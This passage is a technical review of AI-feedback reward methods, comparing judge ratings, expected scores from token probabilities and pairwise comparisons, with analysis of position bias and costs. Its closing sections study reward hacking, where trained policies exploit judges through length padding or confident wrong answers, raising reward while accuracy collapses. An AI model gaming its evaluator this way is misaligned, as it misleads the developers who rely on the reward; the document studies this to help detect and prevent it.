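Even a large judge need not use most of the compute. *Uniworld-V2*, which trains image editors on expected scores, ran its judge on one machine and used three to nine others for training. Having the judge write rationales would have taken more compute, because a language model has to run once more for every token it writes.

Checking each criterion in a rubric separately takes more calls than asking for an overall rating. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) writes one rubric per prompt and reuses it, but needs a yes-or-no call per criterion for every output. These calls can run in parallel. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) average 7.5 criteria. For 16 responses to a prompt, checking that many criteria separately would take about 120 calls, compared with 16 for overall ratings.

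### The founding experiment

Lee and colleagues trained direct-RLAIF policies for summarization and helpful dialogue. The summary policy began as a version of PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and the judge was the general instruction-tuned version. For dialogue, the judge and the initial policy were the same model. They trained the policies using REINFORCE with a learned value function.

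The researchers chose the final version of each policy from four high-reward checkpoints. They had a language model compare the checkpoints' outputs with those of the starting model, and read a dozen examples themselves. This probably removed checkpoints that had learned to exploit the judge, so the results reflect training with some supervision. Three human evaluators then ranked each set of outputs from different policies, without ties.

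The supervised baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning. "Same-size" canonical RLAIF used PaLM 2 XS to label the pairs, so both methods had a judge of the same size.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-RLAIF against the supervised baseline | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size canonical RLAIF against the supervised baseline | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
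| Direct-RLAIF against same-size canonical RLAIF | Summaries | 60% | 56% |
| Direct-RLAIF against the supervised baseline | Helpful dialogue | 66% | – |

The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two outputs' lengths, then estimates the win rate for outputs of equal length. Length accounts for 9 of the 24 percentage points by which direct-RLAIF's win rate against the baseline exceeded 50%. Direct-RLAIF still beats canonical RLAIF after the correction, but by a small margin, with a win rate of 56% instead of 60%. The uncorrected 60% differs significantly from 50%, but the paper reports no such test for the corrected 56%.

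Canonical RLAIF with the larger PaLM 2 L as labeller beat the baseline 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on dialogue, slightly less often than direct-RLAIF did with the small judge. The paper does not compare these policies head to head. It also does not test canonical RLAIF with the small labeller on dialogue, so the evidence that direct-RLAIF beats canonical RLAIF with an equal judge comes only from summarization.

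Lee and colleagues call the dialogue result strict self-improvement, because the policy improved using only ratings from its own starting checkpoint. A model whose answers vary in quality can improve this way if its ratings favour the better ones even slightly, since training then makes those answers more common.

### What the comparison does not isolate

Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage over canonical RLAIF to avoiding distillation and staleness. They note that the two policies differed only in their reward function, but the reward functions differed in several ways.

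In direct-RLAIF the judge rated single summaries, while in the distilled version it compared pairs. The judge, PaLM 2 XS, was poor at comparing. In 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the summaries had swapped places, an error that can't arise when the prompt shows only one summary. Direct-RLAIF might therefore have done better because rating was the easier task for a small model, even if distillation did no harm.

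The prompts also differed. The pairwise prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and had the judge write a rationale first, while the rating prompt defined only the ends of the scale and had the judge give a score immediately. Direct-RLAIF's rewards lay between −1 and 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range, so the same $\beta$ of 0.05 could restrain the two policies by different amounts.

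Staleness is hard to detect in this experiment as well. The reward model for summaries was trained on an OpenAI dataset that included many summaries from other models, so its training data differed from the policy's outputs from the first step. The win rates can't show whether this mismatch grew during training.

Training two more policies would separate the main explanations. A developer would train the first with a reward model that had learned to predict the judge's ratings of a fixed collection of summaries. Comparing it with direct-RLAIF would show the combined effect of distillation and staleness. For the second, the judge would compare each new summary with a reference summary during training, which would show the effect of asking for a comparison instead of a rating.

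The appendices don't compare using the expected score as the reward with using the printed rating. The win rates are therefore evidence for the method as a whole, and we don't know how much the probabilities contribute.

### Later runs with printed ratings

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a baseline that used an overall rating as the reward. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, printed a whole number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt, so some responses to each prompt had to tie because there were only ten possible ratings.

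The policies were tested on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In every row of the table, the reward was a single printed rating from 1 to 10. The rows differ in what the judge read besides the question and the response.

| Extra material for the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
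| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Training on the plain rating did better than fine-tuning on expert answers, which scored 20.4%. Giving the judge a rubric added up to 12 points over the plain rating without changing the rating scale or the readout. A developer with a vague rating prompt may therefore gain more by improving the prompt than by extracting probabilities. However, HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, which may favour policies trained with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where format matters less, the relative gain from rubrics over the plain rating was about 7%, compared with up to 31% on the full HealthBench.

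The researchers also tried different judges with the plain rating. Policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen judges of 32 and 14 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 25.4%, while the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 22.0%. With a rubric, the smallest judge's policy reached 26.7%, higher than the policies of the two larger Qwen judges. This unexpected order suggests that scores vary by a point or two between runs by chance, so only the smallest judge's 4.7-point improvement with the rubric stands out.

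*EQPO* (2025), a paper on training clinical models to perform evenly across patient groups, adds a rating to a reward for correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite rated the quality of each response's reasoning from 1 to 5, and training lasted 50 steps. The experiment compared two training algorithms that both used the rating, so it tests whether the new algorithm can handle such a reward but doesn't measure how much the rating contributes.

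### Later runs with token probabilities

Ji and colleagues argue that rounding matters most when a score serves as a training target, because 3.8 and 4.0 should lead to different updates. *Uniworld-V2* trained with fractional scores, which were the expected scores from a judge that gave no rationale. This training raised the image editor FLUX.1-Kontext [Dev] from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 scores, and people preferred the trained editor to the original for both image quality and following instructions.

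This is a second case, after Lee and colleagues', in which people preferred a policy trained on expected scores to its starting point. The training experiments in *Uniworld-V2* vary the judge's size and the filtering of prompts, but every policy was trained on expected scores. The paper compares expected scores with printed ratings only on agreement with people. Expected scores had a clear lead in that comparison, but it shrank to 63.4% against 62.4% when the judge wrote a rationale first. Both percentages are multiples of 1/194, which suggests that the test had 194 pairs and the results differed by only two pairs.

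Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested how having the judge write a rationale affects training. The judge was trained on human preferences to compare two responses, and the reward was the probability that it preferred the policy's response to a reference response. They report that this probability often collapses towards 0 or 1 after the judge reasons. Across two judge sizes, two kinds of policy and five benchmarks, leaving out the reasoning gave a better result in 14 of 20 comparisons, a worse one in five and a tie in one. Many of the differences are under two points, and the 20 comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs. Still, the results are consistent with the accuracy tests, in which rationales narrowed the distribution and removed much of the benefit of using it.

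In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues compared a judge that produces text with a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data. The judge was much better at picking the preferred response in a pair, but most of that advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards. With 8-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the judge scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, and the policy trained with the reward model scored 33.2%. The judge-trained policy's score rose to 39.4% when the reward was the number of reference responses its response beat, instead of a single probability. That gain may come from making several comparisons per response rather than from replacing probabilities with win-or-lose verdicts.

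## Ratings compared with pairwise AI feedback

Summaries from direct-RLAIF beat those from canonical RLAIF in 60% of comparisons, but the methods differed in several ways, so that result can't show whether a judge gives better feedback by rating outputs or by comparing them. Other studies have tried both formats with the same judge. Their results conflict, partly because there is more than one way to turn a comparison, like a rating, into a number.

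### Soft preference labels

In canonical RLAIF, the judge's renormalised probabilities for "1" and "2" serve as a soft label for the reward model. If the label gives output $y_1$ a probability $p$ of being the better one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2).$$

When $p=1$, this is the standard loss for a human preference. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so training stops widening the gap between the two scores once $\sigma(\Delta)$ reaches $p$.

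A hard label, which records only the printed winner, has no such stopping point. The derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, which is always negative, so the gap keeps growing. When the two outputs start with equal scores, a hard label also pushes them apart five times as strongly as a label of 0.6 does (0.5 against 0.1), so the reward model is trained on a near toss-up as if it were a clear win.

Because the loss is linear in $p$, a developer who can't read the probabilities can sample verdicts from the model instead, and the average loss over many samples will be the same as with the soft label. Greedy decoding doesn't preserve this average, because it turns every probability of 0.6 into a 1.

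Bai and colleagues used answer probabilities this way in *Constitutional AI*. They gave their judge model a conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful reply, and two replies labelled (A) and (B). They then normalised the probabilities of the two answers and used them as labels to train the reward model. They reported much better results with these soft labels than with hard ones, and suspected that the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

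When the judge wrote a rationale first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked better than limits of 0.2 and 0.8. Without a limit, a label of 0.98 trains the reward model toward a gap of 3.9 between the two responses' scores. With the limit, the target gap is 0.41. If almost every verdict hits the limit, the labels are no finer than hard ones and differ only in having a smaller target gap.

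### Averaging over both orders

Position bias complicates pairwise comparisons because a judge's preference can depend on which response comes first. Suppose a judge gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The two printed verdicts contradict each other, so counting them gives a tie, but the average probability is 0.6, which still favours $y_1$.

A simple model shows why averaging works. Let $d$ be the log-odds that the judge would give $y_1$ without any bias, and let the bias add a constant $b$ to the log-odds of whichever output comes first. The two probabilities of $y_1$ are then

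$$\sigma(d+b) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(d-b).$$

The average of the two probabilities is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, however large the bias is. Averaging them therefore picks the response an unbiased judge would prefer, but it understates how strong that preference is. In the example, $d$ is 0.67 and $b$ is 1.52, so an unbiased judge would have given $y_1$ a probability of 0.66. Averaging the log-odds would also give 0.66, although real position bias may vary from pair to pair.

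Position bias can be very large. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight judges on pairs of responses with known human preferences. On average, the judges picked the better response in 63.0% of pairs when it came first and 69.3% when it came second. The researchers suggest that judges handle the second response better because it is closer to the question at the end of the prompt. The effect was much larger for some judges. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked the better of two summaries 27.5% of the time when it came first and 93.8% when it came second. Qwen2-7B had the opposite bias on the same task, picking the better summary 71.5% of the time when it came first and 62.4% when it came second.

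Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much accuracy depends on the stage at which the developer combines results from the two orders. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a rationale and then judged the first response better, worse or equal. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with half a point for a tie.

| How the developer combines the two orders | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most likely verdict in each order, then combine | 56.7% | 57.5% |
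| Average the probabilities, then take the most likely verdict | 73.1% | 78.1% |
| Take the mean in each order, then combine | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| Average the probabilities, then take the mean | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Only the first method does badly, because it discards the strength of each verdict before combining the two orders. Breaking a tie adds at most half a point per pair, so a gain of 16.4 percentage points suggests that the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflicted on about a third or more of the RewardBench pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that having the judge write a rationale made severe position bias more common.

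Picking a winner after averaging causes a problem if the result is used as a label, because it treats every verdict as certain. The verdicts in the second row of the table were usually right, but the wrong ones added so much error that the mean squared error against the human labels was 0.265 on RewardBench, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. A reward model should therefore learn from the averaged probability itself.

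Offering the judge more levels of preference didn't help. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.2% on RewardBench with two options ("better" and "worse"), 73.2% with three, and 70.0% with five, which distinguish slight from large differences.

### Win rates as rewards, and the cost of pairs

A comparison can also serve as a reward without a reward model. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues do this by rewarding each image with its win rate. For $G$ images made from one prompt, the win rate of image $i$ is

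$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,],$$

and group normalisation turns the win rates into advantages. With eight images, every win rate is a multiple of 1/7. Replacing the 1 or 0 for each comparison with the judge's probability that $i$ is better would give a finer reward for the same number of calls.

The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of calls. Rating $G$ outputs takes $G$ calls, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders.

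| Outputs per prompt | Ratings | Pairs, one order | Pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Rating two outputs takes two calls, and so does comparing them in both orders. With more outputs, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of ratings, and each comparison is also longer because the judge reads two outputs. If the prompt and each output are 500 tokens long, the judge reads 16,000 tokens to rate 16 outputs and 360,000 to compare every pair in both orders. Landesberg recorded token use for four responses per prompt, with each pair shown once, and GPT-4.1-mini used 2.4 times as many tokens for comparisons as for ratings.

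These figures apply only to comparisons made during training, since canonical RLAIF labels its pairs beforehand.

Sorting algorithms normally skip most comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that judges' preferences can violate this assumption, so a developer who wants a reliable order still needs a number of comparisons that grows with the square of $G$. Comparing every output with one reference response needs fewer calls: $G$, or $2G$ if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The reward then depends on the reference. If the reference is poor, every output beats it, and the judge's verdicts no longer show which outputs are better.

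A developer can also show the judge all the outputs at once and ask for a ranking. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4o ranked six responses in a single call and put pairs in the right order 86.8% of the time, compared with at most 83.6% for separate ratings and 87.3% for pairwise comparisons. However, this direct ranking had the most position bias of the list formats they tested. Averaging over all orders isn't practical, since eight outputs can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

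### A result in favour of ratings

A study by He and colleagues compared how well ratings and pairwise choices agreed with people's preferences. Ten judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4, rated single responses from 1 to 10 and also picked the better response in each pair. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the prompts described quality in the same words in both formats, so the two formats were more closely matched than in the prompts of Lee and colleagues. A judge's ratings agreed with a person when the person's preferred response got the higher rating. For pairwise choices, the researchers calculated agreement separately for each order of the two responses and averaged the results.

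Ratings did better than pairwise AI feedback in all 28 combinations of judge and dataset with reported results. The table gives the average lead for each dataset, calculated from those results.

| Dataset | Judges | Average lead of ratings | Smallest and largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 10 | 5.8 points | 0.2 and 15.6 |
| Helpful dialogue | 10 | 3.5 points | 0.1 and 6.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 8 | 11.3 points | 0.5 and 23.4 |

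The largest leads for ratings over comparisons are the least trustworthy. On harmless dialogue, GPT-4's agreement was 79.1% with ratings and 55.6% with comparisons, and Llama-3.1-405B's was 81.6% and 60.3%. Judges this strong would be expected to do more than slightly better than chance at choosing the more harmful of two replies. The likely explanation is the wording of the pairwise prompt, which asks for the most harmful response but ends with "Preferred Response=". If a judge completes this line with the less harmful response, the program will record that response as the more harmful one.

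On the other two datasets, it matters more how the results from the two orders are combined. Averaging the two accuracy figures gives half credit for every pair on which the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, as does the worst method in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test. The Llama judge that was right 27.5% of the time in one order and 93.8% in the other must have changed its choice on at least 66% of the summary pairs. If averaging its probabilities had given the correct choice on 70% of those pairs, its agreement would have risen by about 13 points, which is most of the 15.6-point lead that He and colleagues report for ratings with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge.

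The ratings have the opposite problem, because the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties. The judges generated whole-number ratings with greedy decoding, so many pairs must have tied. Suppose 30% of pairs tie and the judge is right on 80% of the rest. Its agreement is 80% if ties are left out, 71% if they get half credit and 56% if they count as errors. Leaving ties out would favour ratings, since a judge that compares two responses directly has to choose between them even on the hard pairs.

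The published percentages are weak evidence of how ties were scored. A figure such as 74.97% isn't possible with exactly 1,000 pairs, so some pairs were probably dropped, and these could have been the ties. But the figures for comparisons also aren't possible with exactly 1,000 pairs, and there the only obvious reason to drop a pair is an unreadable answer. Unreadable answers could also explain the pairs missing from the ratings, so the ties may have received half credit.

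He and colleagues also examined pairs of responses to which Qwen2-72B gave equal ratings. On these pairs, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.83 with GPT-4's, averaged over the three datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that ratings still work for responses of similar quality. However, because both responses in each pair have the same Qwen2 rating, those ratings vary only between prompts. The correlation therefore can't show whether Qwen2 missed a difference between the two responses.

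### A result in favour of comparisons

Landesberg reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-5 as the judge. The responses came mostly from similar Llama policies answering Chatbot Arena prompts, so they were harder to tell apart than typical benchmark pairs. Each response had a stored quality score that served as the reference. Landesberg doesn't explain who or what produced these scores, so the results measure agreement with the reference and not necessarily with people.

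In the main set, which had four responses per prompt, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the ties mentioned earlier occurred in 67% of pairs. Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly. The table compares the results with those from the ratings for the same pairs. The last column gives the improvement over a random choice as a share of the improvement a perfect choice would achieve.

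| Format | Ties | Correct where not tied | Correct, with ties as half | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparisons | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Comparisons are more accurate than ratings however ties are treated. This holds even when ties are left out, although comparisons are then tested on many more of the difficult pairs. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately bad response, which raised the accuracy of both formats.

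GPT-5 gave equal ratings to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one. When it compared those responses directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect many of the differences that its ratings did not show.

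Landesberg got the opposite result in a smaller test. Comparing all six pairs among four responses and picking the response that did best gave worse results than picking the response with the highest rating.

| Judge | Prompts | Ratings | All six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The figures are again shares of the possible improvement. They deserve little weight, because GPT-5's ratings achieved 79.8% of it on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the main set of 5,000. The six calls per prompt also presented each pair in only one order, so the judge's position bias was not corrected. Still, the test shows that good results on isolated pairs don't guarantee a good choice from a group like those a policy produces in training.

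### Whether expected scores close the gap

Landesberg used printed ratings, and an expected score would have broken nearly all of the ties. In the closest experiment, averaging five sampled ratings per response on 500 prompts reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the accuracy of the choice only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Five samples give a noisy estimate of the expected score, so this result probably understates the improvement that token probabilities could give.

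A rough calculation shows what they would have to achieve. On RewardBench, the expected score was right on 72% of the pairs where GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied. If it broke GPT-5's ties equally well, ratings would be correct on about

$$0.402\times 0.752 + 0.598\times 0.72 = 0.73$$

of Landesberg's pairs, up from 60.5%. To match the 80.6% for comparisons, expected scores would have to be right on 84% of the tied pairs. That seems unlikely, since the comparisons themselves were right on 78.5% of those where the reference had a preference.

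Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a more direct test, using both formats and both readouts on the same pairs. These are GPT-4o's results without a rationale.

| Readout | Benchmark | Ratings | Comparisons | Lead of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | RewardBench | 84.0% | 89.7% | 5.7 points |
| Mean | RewardBench | 88.0% | 90.5% | 2.5 points |
| Most likely answer | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 85.6% | 5.1 points |
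| Mean | MT-Bench | 83.2% | 85.9% | 2.7 points |

Using the mean rating instead of the printed one roughly halves the lead of pairwise comparisons on both benchmarks. When a study compares printed ratings with pairwise verdicts, part of the lead therefore comes from the information lost in printing a single rating, and an expected score keeps much of that information. The rest of the lead may come from the pairwise format, which lets the judge check one response against the other. For example, a judge can more easily notice that a solution skips a step when the other solution includes it.

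### The right format depends on the judge

GPT-4o was the strongest of the four judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested, and its result differed from those of the other three. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean. In the middle column, the judge reads both responses in one prompt but still rates each separately. The first three columns of figures are for judges that wrote no rationale. Prometheus-2-7B is a small open model trained to evaluate text.

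| Judge | One rating per prompt | Both rated in one prompt | Picks the better one | Picks the better one after a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

For the small judges, separate ratings beat picking a winner by 5 to 8 points, even when the judge could write a rationale first. Without a rationale, Prometheus did no better than chance on RewardBench and fell to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses requires a stronger judge, and that asking for two ratings in one prompt helps a weak judge because the ratings serve as intermediate steps. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B reached 80.4% accuracy when it gave both ratings in one prompt, against 74.0% when it rated the responses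 separately.

Judge strength explains part of the conflict between the two agreement studies. GPT-5 is far stronger than the small open models that He and colleagues tested, and most of those models would be expected to do better with ratings. Judge strength can't explain the whole conflict, because Llama-3.1-405B also agreed with people more often when it used ratings, by 6.6 points on summaries and 6.2 on helpful dialogue. GPT-4's lead of 0.1 points on helpful dialogue is too small to be meaningful. For the larger judges, the half credit for contradictory verdicts is a more plausible cause, but confirming it would require a rerun that averages probabilities.

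Ratings were more accurate than comparisons in both studies of small judges, and they require fewer calls for large groups, so a developer with a small judge has good reason to use them. With a strong judge, comparisons are probably somewhat more accurate, and the developer has to decide whether a few points of accuracy are worth several times as many calls.

### What happened when the feedback trained a policy

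He and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of feedback. The policy was Qwen2-7B, and the judge, Qwen2-72B, gave feedback during training on responses the policy had just written. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained policies with the starting model. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs and the average output length in characters.

| Training method | Feedback | Summaries | Length | Helpful dialogue | Length | Harmless dialogue |
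|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferences | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 | 83.6% |
| IPO | Preferences | 76.3% | 206 | 79.7% | 649 | 84.9% |
| SLiC | Preferences | 78.3% | 207 | 90.9% | 667 | 84.0% |
| RLOO | Ratings | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 | 84.6% |
| PPO | Ratings | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 185 | 82.2% |
| Imitating the best of four | Ratings | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 | 84.4% |
| Direct advantage regression | Ratings | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 | 85.8% |

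DPO (direct preference optimisation), IPO and SLiC are different losses for learning from pairs. RLOO is an ordinary policy-gradient method that subtracts the average rating of the other responses to the prompt from each response's rating. It is the fairest method to compare with DPO. RLOO beat DPO by 1.8 points on summaries and 1.0 on harmless dialogue but lost by 1.4 on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations between runs of up to 1.5 points.

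Ratings compare better with pairwise feedback once length is taken into account. On helpful dialogue, the RLOO policy came within 1.4 points of the DPO policy, even though its answers averaged 379 characters against 654 and language-model judges often favour longer answers. He and colleagues also report that the methods using ratings needed three to five times fewer annotations to reach their results. On harmless dialogue, all of the methods that trained on live feedback produced replies of about 50 characters or fewer, so those win rates mostly compare very short answers.

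The choice of algorithm made far more difference than the type of feedback. Policies trained on ratings won between 66% and 98% of comparisons on summaries. The researchers attribute PPO's weak results partly to its sensitivity to settings.

Their own method, direct advantage regression, did best on all three tasks, but it isn't clear that finer feedback was the reason. The method fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives each response a weight of

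$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the response, $A$ is the advantage, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of two KL penalties, one that keeps the new policy close to the reference model and one that keeps it close to $\pi_t$. The first factor in the weight reduces the influence of responses that the reference model would rarely write.

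In the experiments, the researchers set $\alpha+\beta$ to 0.05, capped the weights at 20 and normalised the advantages to a standard deviation of 1. If the first factor is close to 1, an advantage of 0.15 gives a weight of $e^3$, or about 20. A response slightly better than average therefore gets the same weight as an outstanding one, while a response with an advantage of −0.15 gets a weight of only 0.05. With these settings, the method largely copies responses above the average and ignores those below it. It needs ratings good enough to put responses on the right side of the average, but it makes little use of how far apart the ratings are.

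*Pref-GRPO* provides evidence favoring pairwise comparisons in image generation. Wang and colleagues trained versions of FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with eight images per prompt. One version used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a model that compares two images. The others used scores from models that rate one image at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the images generated for 600 test prompts met specific requirements.

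| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained generator) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores, summed | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think win rates | 69.5 |

The generator trained on win rates beat the one trained on the best rating-based reward by 5.8 points overall, with the largest leads in rendering text (12.7 points) and logical relationships in a scene (12.0 points). It also scored highest on three measures of image quality that were not used in any training run, so its gains did not come at the expense of appearance.

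These runs changed both the reward model and the format. UnifiedReward-Think reasons about the images before it chooses, and that alone could help with text and logic, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from reasoning and how much from comparing. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates would not separate the two, because it would only replace each score with its rank.

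Wang and colleagues argue that win rates avoid the illusory advantages that tiny differences in score produce. But a consistent judge's win rates only rank the images, so group normalisation gives them the same spread however similar the images are. Comparisons help if the judge chooses almost at random between near-identical images, but a judge that prefers dark images would still make the same error every time.

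In the closest comparison for text, by Song and colleagues, training with their rating judge produced a better policy than training with RRM, a judge that compares responses. The two judges had different training, so this result has the same weakness as the one from *Pref-GRPO*, though it favors ratings rather than comparisons.

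## What optimisation does to errors in the score

A rating can be wrong because the judge happened to draw an unlikely number, or because its whole rating distribution sits too high or too low. If $q$ is an output's true quality on the rating scale, a sampled rating is

$$X = q + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise, which averages zero, and $b$ is the judge's bias on that output. The expected score is $q+b$, so it removes the noise and keeps the bias. A bias that is equal for all outputs does no harm, since training compares outputs. A bias that favours long outputs over short ones becomes part of what the policy learns.

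A policy's accuracy can fall while its reward rises, even when most of the noise in the reward has been averaged away. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in the answer's favour, which has an eighth of the sampling variance of a single vote. The reward kept rising during training, but the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

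### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a developer samples 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is $S = Q + E$, where quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77. Since $S$ has a variance of 2, the chosen output's score averages $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so

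$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \tfrac12 S,$$

and the gain in quality is only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error. Errors average zero over all 16 outputs, but not in the one with the highest score, because a lucky error helped it to win.

Choosing by quality itself would have gained 1.77, which would take about 100 outputs with the flawed score. If the error is all sampling noise, replacing printed ratings with expected scores raises the gain to 1.77, but if it is bias, the gain stays at 1.25.

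Selection in practice can do worse than this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge its own programs. Picking a program that the model had accepted, rather than taking a single sample, raised the acceptance rate from about 47% to 88% but raised the share that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

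### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Selection can only pick from errors that have already occurred, while training can make them more common. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of outputs, but an error that depends on something the policy controls, such as length, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

A small model shows the consequence. Let $Q$ be the quality of an output's content and $Z$ its length, measured in standard deviations from the average. Under the reference model both are independent standard normal variables. The judge's score is $Q + Z$, so it rewards length, while the true quality is $Q - Z^2/4$, so outputs far from the usual length are worse. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, which here raises the means of $Q$ and $Z$ by $1/\beta$ and leaves their variances unchanged. The score therefore gains $2/\beta$,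 while the true quality gains

$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −1.25 | 25 |

As optimisation gets stronger, the harm from padding eventually outweighs the benefit of better content. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees no sign of this change.

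### Judge scores that rose without better outputs

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this divergence with token probabilities as the reward. It trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judge model scored each solution without a reference answer, and its calibrated yes-or-no probability was the reward. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps, averaged over runs.

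| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang repeated the training with known answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller policy showed no clear gain but didn't collapse, so the falls to 9% and 2% are hard to attribute to anything except the reward.

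Many of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were fluent and confident without justification. One added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gave it a reward of 0.82. In a run that Wang checked, accepted wrong answers averaged 186 tokens and other answers 183, so length did not explain why the judge accepted them.

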